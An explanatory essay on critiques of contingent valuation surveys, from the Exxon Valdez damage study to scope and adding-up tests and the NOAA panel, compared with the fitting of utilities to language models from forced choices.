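# Contingent valuation critiques and the utilities fitted to language models: scope insensitivity, embedding effects and the worth of a doubtful number

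## Two ways of asking for values: the oil-spill surveys and the forced choices put to language models

Contingent valuation is a survey method for putting a money value on goods that nobody buys or sells, such as clear air over a national park or a coast without oil on it. Interviewers describe the good and a public programme that would provide it, then ask people what they would pay for the programme, or how they would vote if it cost their household a stated sum. Economists had worked on the method for decades before the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 made billions of dollars depend on whether the answers meant anything. Critics held that the answers do not reflect preferences as economic theory defines them, and defenders replied that the critics had tested bad surveys.

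Since 2025 researchers have carried out a similar exercise on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model thousands of choices between two described outcomes, fit a number (a "utility") to each outcome so that the numbers reproduce the choices, and use those numbers to calculate how much of one thing is worth a given amount of another. Some of the published trade-offs compare the value of human lives in different countries. Researchers cannot check such figures against a market, which was also the problem with the oil-spill surveys. How far the criticism of those surveys applies to the new figures depends a good deal on how each procedure turns answers into numbers.

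### The spill and the two estimates

Just after midnight on March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska. About 11 million gallons of crude oil spilled in less than five hours, and by August the oil had spread across nearly 10,000 square miles of water and fouled more than 1,000 miles of shoreline. Searchers collected 22,600 dead birds, and scientists estimated that between 75,000 and 150,000 had died.

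Alaska sued. Private parties claimed the losses that had prices, such as those to commercial fishing. The other losses were harder to value because so few people ever went to the Sound, but many Americans who had never been there and never would go minded what had happened to it. Economists call the value people place on a good they never use its passive-use value, or "existence value" in older texts. The agricultural economist Randall (1993), in *Passive-use values and contingent valuation*, pointed out that remote places are pristine partly because hardly anyone visits them. A damage rule that counts only visits would therefore push the riskiest activities towards the most unspoiled places.

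In *Ohio v. U.S. Department of the Interior*, also in 1989, a federal appeals court held that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive use. That loss still had to be measured, and Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) observe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* that passive use leaves no trace in behaviour. An angler's trips are some evidence of what fishing is worth to her, but a person in Ohio who is glad that the Sound is clean makes no trip. If that person's loss can be measured at all, it has to be by asking.

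The State of Alaska funded the Exxon Valdez survey, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) reported to the state's Attorney General in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*. They found that the median household would pay $31 to prevent another such spill, or $2.8 billion across the country's English-speaking households. The state also funded four other economic studies of the spill, on sport fishing, tourism and the cost of replacing birds and mammals, according to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Economic Impacts of the Spill*.

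Hausman, Leonard and McFadden (1995), economists on the other side, modelled how many recreational trips people take and how they divide them among the available sites in *A utility-consistent, combined discrete choice and count data model*. They valued the damage as the value of the trips lost to the spill, which Randall gives as $3.8 million.

The funding on this side is harder to trace to individual studies. Carson (2012) recounts in *Contingent Valuation* that Exxon sponsored research in preparation for the case and presented it at a conference, whose papers Hausman edited. Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, also paid a consulting firm, Cambridge Economics, for a series of studies testing whether contingent valuation is reliable. Randall, a defender of the method, does not say who paid for the recreation estimate, only what the industry stood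 to gain from it. A polluter could escape restoration costs that were "grossly disproportionate" to the value of the thing restored. The roughly $3 billion that Exxon had spent on the clean-up would surely have counted as grossly disproportionate to $3.8 million of lost recreation.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 700, but they don't contradict each other, because they measure different losses. The recreation model assigns no loss to a household that never meant to visit. The survey's random sample happened to include no Alaskan households, so it included very few of the people who did visit. The two sides disagreed about whether a household that never meant to visit had lost anything a court could count, and whether its answer to an interviewer was evidence of how much it had lost.

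Exxon settled with the governments, so no court ever decided their claim for damages. *Exxon to Pay Record One Billion Dollars in Criminal Fines* sets out a first deal, under which Exxon was to pay $900 million in civil damages and a $100 million criminal fine. The Alaska Senate adjourned without a decision on it, and the civil part fell through in May 1991, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Exxon-Alaska Civil Oil Spill Pact Collapses*. Talks resumed that September and ended within the month, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council lists the final terms as $900 million in civil payments spread over ten years, $100 million in criminal restitution, and a $150 million fine, of which the court forgave $125 million.

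The settlement is weak evidence that anyone at Exxon believed the survey's estimate, though Carson comes close to treating it as a verdict on the survey. He writes that Exxon saw the results and that the parties then settled for "approximately $3 billion", almost exactly the survey's figure. But that total includes some $2 billion that Exxon had spent on response and restoration, and Carson himself notes that the response spending would not have counted towards its liability. The damages and restitution alone came to about a third of the survey's estimate. Randall, writing much closer to the event, says that the parties agreed before the contingent valuation studies were complete. Both accounts could be true, since interviewing began in January 1991 and the finished report is dated November 1992, so early results may well have circulated before the settlement.

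### From a vote to a dollar figure

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get a stated good. In symbols, let v(y, q) be how well off a household is with income y when the environment is in state q. Its WTP for an improvement from q₀ to q₁ is the sum that solves

v(y − WTP, q₁) = v(y, q₀).

At that price the household is equally well off whether it pays for the improvement or keeps its money and goes without. Strictly, the lawsuit called for the least that people would accept as compensation for losing a clean Sound, because the public already owned it. Carson and colleagues instead asked what people would pay, because respondents tend to find an offer to sell a public coastline implausible. They accepted that this would understate the damage.

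Interviewers described a programme and asked people to vote on it, rather than to state the most they would pay. They explained that, unless something changed, scientists expected another spill of the same size in the Sound within ten years. Under the programme, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker out to open sea, which they said would make such a spill virtually impossible. The oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay a single extra charge with its federal taxes. Interviewers then named a cost and asked, "would you vote for the program or against it?"

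The referendum format has a theoretical advantage. If the government can compel payment and respondents face a single take-it-or-leave-it price, they have no reason to vote against the programme when they want it at that price, or for it when they don't. Respondents asked to name the most they would pay might overstate or understate it.

Each vote in this format carries little information. A "yes" at $30 shows only that the household's WTP is at least $30. So the researchers randomly assigned households to four versions of the questionnaire, with prices of $10, $30, $60 and $120. As the price rose, the share voting for the programme fell from 67 percent to 52, 51 and 34 percent. A second question offered a higher price to those who had voted for the programme and a lower price to the rest. This narrows the range of each household's possible WTP, but it weakens the argument that respondents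 will answer honestly, since a respondent who hears a new price may suspect waste or a worse programme.

To turn such votes into a WTP estimate, economists often use a random-utility model. It treats a choice as the result of a systematic part, which the analyst estimates, and a random part, which the analyst cannot see. Say that a household's net gain from the programme at price X is α − βX + ε. Here α is the attraction of the programme if it cost nothing, β is how much each dollar of tax takes away from that attraction, and ε stands for everything particular to the household. The household votes yes when the sum is positive. If ε follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal bell curve with somewhat fatter tails, the result is the logit formula:

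P(yes at price X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βX))).

The median WTP is the price at which exactly half of the households vote yes. The formula gives one half when α − βX = 0, so

median WTP = α/β.

Take some invented votes. In one town 71 percent vote yes at $10 and 14 percent vote yes at $100. The logit formula makes the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), a straight line in the price. That logarithm is about 0.9 at $10 and −1.8 at $100, a fall of 2.7 over 90 dollars, so β = 0.03. Tracing the line back to a price of zero gives α = 1.2. The median WTP is then 1.2/0.03 = $40. (With real data a computer finds the α and β that make all the votes together most probable, but the logic is the same.)

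The division gives the midpoint and also cancels the scale of utility, which has no natural unit. α and β are meaningful only relative to the spread of ε. If that spread were twice as large, both estimates would halve and their ratio would still be $40. The ratio is in dollars because the question includes a price.

The formula has its awkward side. With α = 1.2 it predicts that 23 percent of households would vote against the programme even if it were free. Carson and colleagues fitted a different curve, the Weibull, which starts from 100 percent at a price of zero:

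share willing to pay at least X = exp(−(X/58.4)^0.558).

Setting this equal to one half gives a median of $30.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about $26 to $35. Multiplying the median by 90.8 million English-speaking households gives the $2.8 billion.

The total loss to the public would normally be estimated by multiplying the mean WTP by the number of households. Alaska's researchers used the median because the mean depends heavily on the few households with the highest WTP, where the survey had little data. The same Weibull curve that puts the median at $30 puts the mean at $97. Allowing for a block of households with a WTP of exactly zero lowers the mean to $79, which would make the total $7.19 billion. A third method assumes no curve and credits every household with the lowest sum consistent with its votes. It gives $53.60 and a total of $4.87 billion. The same 1,043 interviews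 therefore support totals from under $3 billion to over $7 billion, depending on the statistic, and Alaska's researchers put forward the lowest of these as a floor. That choice partly answers the suspicion that a plaintiff's survey will overestimate the loss, but it doesn't settle whether the votes expressed a value for Prince William Sound.

### From forced choices to a fitted utility

The procedure for language models that has attracted the most attention comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), a paper led from the Center for AI Safety. They distinguish revealed preferences, which an analyst infers from what someone does, from stated preferences, which come from asking, and they place their own method mainly in the second group. Contingent valuation is also a stated-preference method.

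The forced-choice method starts with a list of outcomes, each a short piece of text. The main set has 500, among them "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model sees two of these as option A and option B, introduced as observations about the state of the world, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The choice is called forced because the model has to reply with one letter and cannot call the two equal or decline to compare them.

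A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce an A one time and a B the next. Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues therefore sample each comparison repeatedly, in both orders, and pool the counts. In an invented example, the model picks outcome x in 9 of 10 samples when x comes first and in 5 of 10 when x comes second. That makes 14 out of 20, so the estimated probability that the model prefers x is 0.70.

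Pooling removes a model's lean towards one position from the average, but it also hides that lean. A model that always answers "A", whatever the options are, gets a pooled probability of exactly 0.50, as does a model that chooses between the two outcomes at random, so both appear indifferent.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to sample each one repeatedly. An algorithm therefore uses the answers so far to choose whichever pair is likely to be most informative next.

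The pooled probabilities then go into a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single value. The curve for outcome x has its centre at μx, which is the fitted utility people usually quote, and a spread of σx. To predict a choice, the model in effect draws one value from each outcome's curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with its centre at μx − μy and a variance of σx² + σy². The probability that x wins is the part of that curve above zero:

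P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Suppose μx = 1.1, μy = 0.6, σx = 0.6 and σy = 0.8. The numerator is then 0.5 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that x wins about 69% of the time, close to the 70% in the invented counts above.

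It is easy to find values that fit a single pair of outcomes, but each outcome's one μ and one σ must account for all of its comparisons. If x has a higher μ than y, and y has a higher μ than z, the formula must predict that x usually beats z. If a language model usually chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, no values will fit its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat a good fit as evidence that the preferences are coherent.

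The fitted utilities have no unit. Adding 10 to every μ leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every μ and every σ. A utility of 1.1 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the utilities of other outcomes on the same scale. In the survey, the tax supplied dollars as the common unit, or numeraire. The fitted utilities have such a unit only if the researchers include sums of money among the outcomes.

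One experiment in the same paper does use money in that role, and its method is almost the same as the referendum's. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of between 1 and 60 months. They varied the later sum from $500 to $30,000 and fitted a logistic curve to the choices. As with the $40 in the invented town, the model was taken to be indifferent at the sum where the curve crosses one half.

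For goods that come in quantities, they add one more step. They write outcomes of the form "N units of X", fit a utility to each as before, and then draw a curve through the results:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here a and b are constants for the good in question, and ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, going from 10 units to 20 adds 0.35, as does going from 1,000 to 2,000. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curve often fits very well.

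An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that have the same fitted utility as one unit of another. If ten units of the first good have the same utility as one of the second, the rate is ten to one.

### The two procedures side by side

The referendum is also a forced choice. The voter either keeps X dollars and runs the risk of a spill or gives up the X dollars and is safe. The logit and Thurstone formulas are similar but use slightly different bell curves for the random part. Thurstone's also allows some outcomes to have a wider spread than others.

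However, the percentages that go into the formulas mean different things. When 52 percent of households vote yes at $30, the figure describes a population in which each household answers once at a given price. Most of the spread comes from differences between households, such as their income and how much they care about sea otters. When a language model picks x in 70 percent of samples, there is only one respondent, and the spread is its own inconsistency. If one person answered the same survey question twenty times and said yes fourteen times, a researcher would start to doubt the question.

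The interviewers in the Alaska survey also tried to make the choice feel like a purchase. Before the vote, they read out reasons to refuse, including that a household paying for the programme would have less money for things it cared about more. Only 3 of the 1,043 respondents agreed to an amount above 2 percent of their income. Nobody collected the tax, but Carson argues that people have reason to answer truthfully as long as they think the government may act on the survey. The standard prompt for a language model includes no income or cost, and nothing in it suggests that the answer will have consequences.

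The two methods also differ in how fully they describe the good. The oil-spill interviewers spent almost half of a 40-minute interview describing the spill and the escort ships, with maps and photographs, and asked further questions to check what respondents had understood. A language model gets a sentence or so per outcome. It may have learned a great deal about the subject in training, but the prompt does not establish which details, if any, are relevant to the choice.

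| | Referendum survey | Utilities fitted to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | | |
| Question | Hypothetical | Hypothetical |
| Market to check against | None | None |
| Statistical model | Random utility (logit, for example) | Random utility (Thurstone) |
| **Different** | | |
| Respondents | Many people, one vote each at a given price | One model, many samples in both orders |
| Budget | Household income | None |
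| Payment | A tax in prospect | None, and none in prospect |
| Unit of the result | Dollars | No unit, unless money is among the outcomes |

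## The case that survey values do not measure preferences

Every formula that turns votes into dollars assumes that households already know, at least roughly, how much money they would give up for a good such as a cleaner coast. Critics of contingent valuation doubted that most people have any such figure for a good they have never bought or used. If the critics are right, a survey will still produce a median and a confidence interval, because most people give a number when asked for one, but the median won't measure a preference that people held before the interview.

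The doubt goes back to a 1984 workshop, where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed a graph of what Toronto residents said they would pay in extra taxes to protect fish stocks. He argued that the amount for all the lakes in Ontario was only slightly higher than the amount for the lakes of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that Kahneman never published a statistical test of this claim, and that the amount for Ontario in the graph is about 50 percent higher. But even a 50 percent increase is small for so many more lakes.

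Kahneman also argued that economists had missed the problem because they had mostly asked the same respondents about both amounts. This design is called an internal scope test. Someone who has just priced a few lakes and is then asked about a whole province can tell that the second answer should be larger. In an external scope test, different people see each amount, so nobody has an earlier answer to adjust. The best-known external test took place in two shopping malls in Georgia.

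### A hundred times as many birds

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment simple enough for a judge or jury to follow. The researchers were economists working with the Research Triangle Institute, which Exxon had hired after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. One of them had read in a newspaper that more birds died in open ponds of waste oil in the American south-west than in the spill. The bird deaths in the ponds could be counted, and they stirred less feeling than the spill did.

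In May and June 1991, about 1,200 shoppers recruited in the two malls filled in a questionnaire on migratory waterfowl. They read that birds on the Central Flyway, one of four main migration routes across the United States, die when they land in the ponds. New federal rules could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Respondents then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. Each shopper received at random one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save a year: about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

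The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

These figures come from 855 usable answers, between 281 and 288 for each version. Desvousges and colleagues excluded another 350, mostly because the respondent gave no number or wrote a zero in protest at the question. The remaining answers still varied so much that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The $8 gap between the smallest and largest programmes has a standard error of about $15, so the true gap could easily have been $30, which would still be a small rise for a hundredfold increase in birds.

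Exxon paid for the study, but Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass. He and his colleagues also maintain that Exxon put very few constraints on their work.

The wording of the questionnaire is a more serious worry. To help people grasp the numbers, each version also described them as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the flyway, using the phrases "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". A shopper who went by the percentages saw three small amounts. If she cared more about the flock's survival than about each bird, she had little reason to pay more for the largest programme. Desvousges and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that if preferences really are flat over this range, surveys are of little use for the many accidents that harm only a small part of a wildlife population. That is a fair point about damage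 claims, but the shoppers may still have answered truthfully.

### Paying less for more, and voting differently from naming a price

A companion experiment in the same malls is harder to explain in that way. Some shoppers priced local response centres that would prevent 90 percent of the environmental damage from oil spills of under 50,000 gallons. Others priced the same local centres plus regional ones, which would also prevent 75 percent of the damage from larger spills. The second programme contains everything in the first, so nobody who understood it should have valued it less. The mean for the smaller programme was $144 and for the larger one $95, though the median was $50 for both. (Carson suspects that the lower success rate for large spills put respondents off.)

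Desvousges and colleagues also offered both programmes to other shoppers as a yes-or-no choice at a stated price, much like the vote in the Alaska survey. The prices ran from $10 to $1,000 a year. At $1,000, 30 percent still agreed to pay for the smaller programme and 38 percent for the larger. In a linear model of these answers, mean willingness to pay for the larger programme was $354, nearly four times the average when shoppers named a sum themselves. The estimate also depended heavily on the highest price. In one comparison, leaving out everyone asked about $1,000 cut the mean from $436 to $125.

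Daniel McFadden, another economist on Exxon's team and later a Nobel laureate, had the same difficulty valuing wilderness areas in the western United States. In *Contingent Valuation and Social Choice* (1994), he compared ways of asking people what they would pay to preserve such areas and found that their answers depended on the form of the question. A household that would pay at most $60 for a programme should write down $60 when asked for a sum and vote yes at any price below that. When the two methods give very different distributions of willingness to pay, at least one of them is not measuring what households would pay.

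People who have no figure in mind may take the price in the question as a hint about what a reasonable person would pay, which would help to explain why so many agreed to $1,000. In early trials of the version that asked people to name a sum, respondents often talked about what they usually gave to charity or tried to work out their fair share of the cost, neither of which is the most they would pay for the programme.

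### One good inside another

In *Valuing public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) used a short telephone survey to ask three groups about the same good, varying whether it was presented alone or as part of a broader category. The first group said what it would pay for better environmental services, a broad category meant to include disaster preparedness. These respondents then said how much of their total was for disaster preparedness, and how much of that was for rescue equipment and personnel. The second group said what it would pay for disaster preparedness, then how much of that amount was for rescue. The third was asked only about rescue.

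Carson reproduces the answers. The table gives the mean for each group, with the median in brackets.

| Good | Started with environmental services (66 people) | Started with disaster preparedness (78 people) | Asked only about rescue (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 ($10) | $151.60 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 ($1) | $74.65 ($16) | $122.64 ($25) |

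The bottom row shows the embedding effect. Respondents valued rescue equipment and personnel at a mean of about $123 when asked about them alone and $14 when they were part of the largest package. A government deciding whether to buy the equipment could justify very different budgets, depending on how the interviewer introduced the subject.

The first figures in each column are also similar. The mean was between $120 and $155 whichever good came first, even though the goods ranged from one part of the emergency services to the whole environment. Carson thinks the first group had little reason to suppose that "environmental services" covered disaster preparedness, which would undermine the comparison between the two larger packages. The median, however, falls by half for the smallest good.

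Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were buying "moral satisfaction", the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. A person can get much the same feeling from a small cause as from a large one, so the amount she offers barely depends on what the money would achieve. Once she has paid for the feeling, adding another cause raises her offer only a little. On this reading, the figure from an oil-spill survey is roughly what people would pay to have done something about the environment, and a much smaller spill could have produced a similar figure.

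Economists were not much troubled by the motive, because in economic theory a person's willingness to pay $50 for cleaner water counts the same whether she is moved by the fish or by her conscience. But this defends the method only if she would really pay, and if the payment is for cleaner water in particular. If she would have offered that same $50 for any one of a dozen causes, adding up the answers from a dozen surveys would count the same money twelve times.

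How people would pay may also affect whether they treat the question as a request for a donation. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994) reports a test of a psychological model in which people act because they feel morally obliged to help. The model explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. The Alaska survey, which the critics most wanted to discredit, used a tax, so this result makes the moral-satisfaction reading of that survey less secure.

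### An attitude written in dollars

Kahneman and several colleagues later developed a broader account that did not depend on donors' feelings. Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993), in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, compared an economic and a psychological analysis of the answers. The oil company Chevron helped to fund the work. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, then used the "headline method", in which respondents read a brief statement about a threat to the environment or public health and a single sentence describing a possible measure against it. Some respondents said how much they would contribute, while others rated either the measure or how satisfying it would be to contribute.

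In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999), Kahneman, Ritov and David Schkade argued that respondents in these surveys report the strength of an attitude, on a scale that happens to be in dollars. Psychologists use "attitude" for a favourable or unfavourable response to something, which can be strong or weak. In the paper's data, public issues came out in much the same order whether people gave sums of money or used other scales, such as ratings of importance.

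The account explains why the number of birds made so little difference. Respondents react to a mental picture of a typical case, perhaps a single exhausted bird covered in oil. The picture and the feeling it provokes are the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, even though respondents are told the number.

It also explains why people who seem equally concerned give such different dollar amounts. A rating scale from 0 to 10 has fixed ends, but respondents have no guide to how many dollars correspond to being fairly upset, so one writes $10 and another $500. In the bird study, the standard deviation was roughly twice the mean, and even the best statistical model, which included respondents' age, opinions and hobbies, explained little of the variation.

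According to the attitude account, people's concern for birds doesn't come with a rate of exchange between birds and dollars. That concern can still influence their answers, so the answers needn't be random. In all three versions of the bird study, shoppers who had hunted waterfowl offered more than the rest, as did those who thought that any waterfowl death was a serious problem. Both patterns fit the attitude account, but they also fit ordinary preferences, so they don't help much in choosing between the two explanations.

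### The adding-up test

A scope test can detect a respondent who ignores quantity, but it can't determine how much more she should pay for the larger amount. Economic theory rarely predicts the difference, since a second clean lake may be worth far less than the first. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman wanted an exact test that allowed for this. In *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), they argued that surveys about goods with no market need to pass tests of internal consistency, particularly adding-up tests.

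The test needs two programmes, A and B, and three groups of respondents:

1. The first group says what it would pay for A.
2. The second group hears that A is already in place and says what it would pay to have B as well.
3. The third group says what it would pay for A and B together.

The first two answers should add up to the third. To see why, go back to v(y, q), a household's well-being at income y in state q. Let a be the most it would pay for A, starting with neither programme:

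v(y − a, A) = v(y, neither).

Now suppose the household has paid a and has A. Let b be the most it would then pay for B:

v(y − a − b, A and B) = v(y − a, A).

The right-hand side of the second equation is the left-hand side of the first, so

v(y − (a + b), A and B) = v(y, neither).

This means that a + b is exactly what the household would pay for both programmes together. The argument assumes only that the household ranks combinations of money and environment consistently. It holds however much A and B are worth, and whether or not B is worth less once A exists.

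The one difference in real surveys is that the second group usually gets A without paying for it, so each household in that group is richer by a than the household in the equations. If a is $30, most households would hardly notice the difference, so critics treat it as too small to matter. Carson objects that such tests rest on strong assumptions about the form of people's preferences.

Three invented sets of answers show how the two tests can disagree.

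| Respondents | A alone | B once A is in place | A and B together | Scope test | Adding-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value B less once they have A | $30 | $10 | $40 | Pass | Pass |
| Want nothing more once they have A | $30 | $0 | $30 | Fail | Pass |
| Pay about the same for whatever comes up | $30 | $28 | $35 | Pass | Fail |

The adding-up test is stricter than a scope test because it requires an exact sum, not just a rise. The respondents in the last row pay $5 more for both programmes than for A, which would pass a scope test with a large enough sample. Yet they value B at $5 as part of a package and $28 by itself. The adding-up test is also fairer to people who want only a limited amount of a good. The respondents in the middle row fail the scope test although there is nothing wrong with their preferences. If the shoppers in the bird study cared about the flock and not the number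 of deaths, an adding-up test could have shown that their answers were consistent.

Defenders of contingent valuation have accepted much the same standard. In *Embedding Effects in Contingent Valuation*, Randall and Hoehn (1993) hold that a package should have the same total value regardless of the order in which people price its parts. They think this is where economic and psychological explanations of embedding differ, and they cite one experiment whose results agreed with the economic prediction.

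Diamond, Hausman and two colleagues applied the idea in a telephone survey about wilderness areas that faced development. They first ran a scope test on three areas: Selway-Bitterroot (1.3 million acres), Bob Marshall (1.0 million) and Washakie (0.7 million). A different group of respondents priced each area, and a statistical test found no significant difference between their answers (p = 0.42). Carson analyzed the same data taking the sizes into account and found that respondents were willing to pay more for larger areas.

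Other versions of the questionnaire changed how many areas were already due for development, so that respondents priced the same kind of good from different starting points. Diamond and Hausman report that contingent valuation failed adding-up tests and that they knew of no survey that had passed one. But Carson points out that the later wilderness comparisons depend on the finding that all three areas have the same value, and he disputes that finding.

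Two other figures from the experiment avoid that problem. Mean willingness to pay was $28.54 for protecting Selway-Bitterroot when no other area was due for development, and $78.90 for protecting all 57 areas in the study. The difference has a p-value below 0.001, and Carson is right that, as a scope test, the comparison clearly rejects scope insensitivity.

The same figures look worse under an adding-up test. People who priced Selway-Bitterroot on its own could assume that the other 56 areas would be kept, so they were valuing the last addition to the whole. Subtracting their $28.54 from the $78.90 offered for all 57 areas leaves about $50 for the other 56, which have roughly nine-tenths of the land. If all acres were alike, and each further acre were worth no more than the one before, the last tenth of the land could be worth at most a tenth of the total, or about $8. Respondents offered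 more than three times as much. Selway-Bitterroot may be an exceptional place, or people may have feared that one development would lead to others. But the figures are also much like what people would offer if they had a usual price for "a wilderness area" and gave little thought to how many others there were.

### No preferences, or preferences badly measured?

Diamond and Hausman attributed the surveys' failures to "an absence of preferences" rather than to flaws in survey methods, and so thought that improvement was unlikely. A researcher can rewrite a confusing question, but clearer wording cannot elicit a preference from a respondent who has no trade-off to report and is making one up as she answers.

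Diamond and Hausman acknowledged that inconsistent answers can always have either cause. They proposed to decide between the two by looking at every survey that had tested for consistency, and at the time they knew of none that had passed. Their argument is an induction from repeated failure, so it is weaker if the failed surveys had other faults in common.

The bird study gives it little support. People with no preference about the number of birds would be expected to give equal answers, but so would people who care about the flock, or who read "less than 1 percent" and took the difference to be trivial. The result also looks less stable in another version of the experiment, in which Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people at a market-research firm and had them think aloud while answering. The means were $84, $62 and $122, again with no significant difference. Carson found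 that values rose steadily with the number of birds once he dropped the two highest answers, but a result that depends on two people out of 87 isn't strong evidence for either side.

The embedding effect is weaker evidence still, at least when it means that a good is worth less as part of a larger package. Randall and Hoehn point out that the argument against contingent valuation must also assume that a good's true value does not depend on what comes with it. They tested this assumption on ordinary food, using a model of household spending in the Dominican Republic. An 80 percent cut in the price of rice was worth 23.3 pesos to a household when it came first in a series of price cuts and 14.8 pesos when it came tenth, a fall of 36 percent. For a 95 percent cut, the fall was 55 percent. These falls do not show that the households lack preferences about rice. In Kahneman and Knetsch's survey,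 the value of rescue equipment fell by 88 percent after only two larger packages. That seems steep, but it differs from the rice result only in degree, and people may have little spare money set aside for public causes.

The gap between the sums people name and the sums they vote to pay is more damaging, but it too shows only that at least one way of asking is faulty. It would support the claim that people have no preference if every format produced a different figure and there were no good reason to trust one over the others. But economists had a reason to favour a vote at a single price. The critics' best reply is that voting gave such poor results in the oil-spill experiment, where more than a third of respondents agreed to pay $1,000 a year for the larger programme.

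Failures of adding up come closest to proving Diamond and Hausman's claim, because satiation cannot explain them, but they do not prove it. A respondent in the second group has to believe that A is already in place and leave it out of her answer. If she doubts the story, or if the interviewer's "wilderness area" makes her think of wilderness in general, she will state too high a value for B even though her preferences are consistent, because she is answering a different question from the one the economist meant to ask.

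Unlike a list of failures, the attitude account explains what people are doing when they answer. It fits the bird study, the wide spread of the sums and the similar rankings on different scales. It also explains why a better questionnaire might not help, because a vivid description of an oiled bird could strengthen the feeling without making anyone think about how many birds there are. But people can have an attitude and a preference at once. A keen angler has warm feelings about a river and also knows quite well what a day on it is worth to her. Evidence that answers express attitudes therefore does not by itself show that people have no preferences.

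After months of listening to respondents, Desvousges and colleagues thought that people took the exercise seriously but solved the problem in different ways, only some of which had anything to do with economic value. This is a more mixed picture than a general absence of preferences. If they are right, a survey average combines real trade-offs with charitable habits and guesses about cost. Better questions might or might not lead more people to make real trade-offs.

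The surveys that failed were also all quick. Kahneman and Knetsch used a short telephone interview, the wilderness researchers also worked by telephone, and the mall shoppers filled in a form in 10 to 12 minutes. Desvousges and colleagues knew of no experiment showing that long personal interviews would fix the problems, and they did not expect one to show it. But they had not run such an experiment themselves, so they based their prediction about carefully made surveys on results from quick ones.

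## The case that well-made surveys do measure value

Defenders of contingent valuation accepted that a ten-minute questionnaire in a shopping mall could produce much the same figure for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, but they argued that a careful survey need not. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing the damage from future oil spills, so NOAA asked a panel of outside experts whether the method could reliably measure lost passive-use value.

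### The panel's conditional approval

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired the panel. The other members were three economists, Edward Leamer, Paul Portney and Roy Radner, and Howard Schuman, an expert on how the wording of survey questions changes the answers. Carson notes that Kahneman, Diamond, Hausman, McFadden and Desvousges all testified before the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies.

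Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, accepted that each further bird might be worth less than the one before, but doubted that the value could fall as suddenly as the mall shoppers' answers implied. The shoppers offered $80 for the first 2,000 birds, or 4 cents a bird, but only $8 more for the next 198,000, or about 0.004 cents a bird. The panel also acknowledged that the percentages in the questionnaire might have led shoppers to see the three programmes as essentially the same.

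Nobody can check passive-use values against behaviour, so the panel regarded consistency among the answers as the minimum requirement for trusting them. It intended its guidelines to make consistent answers more likely.

| Guideline | The panel's reason |
|---|---|
| Interview a random sample, preferably face to face | Mail surveys miss much of the population, and people with strong views are more likely to reply |
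| Ask for a yes-or-no vote at a stated cost | People rarely have to price a public good, and naming a huge sum is a free way to make a point |
| Ask what people would pay, not what compensation they would accept | It gives the lower figure |
| Remind people of similar places that are undamaged and of other uses for their money | They may otherwise spend too much on the one problem put to them |
| Offer a "no answer" option, and ask people why they voted as they did | Many people will answer a question that they do not understand |

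The panel also listed faults that would lead it to call a survey's findings unreliable. One was "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult", and the survey's designers had to prove that their work was free of it. They could not do so by asking each respondent about spills of several sizes, because the panel thought this would force respondents to give different answers without making those answers more realistic. The panel did not say how much responsiveness would be adequate.

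The panel of Arrow and colleagues thought that surveys that followed its guidelines could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court's assessment of damages. The panel expected hypothetical questions to overstate what people would pay, so it told researchers to choose the lower figure wherever the method left a choice. The polluter would then argue that respondents had thought too little about substitutes, the government would reply that it had already been cautious, and a judge or jury would decide the final amount, as in other damage cases.

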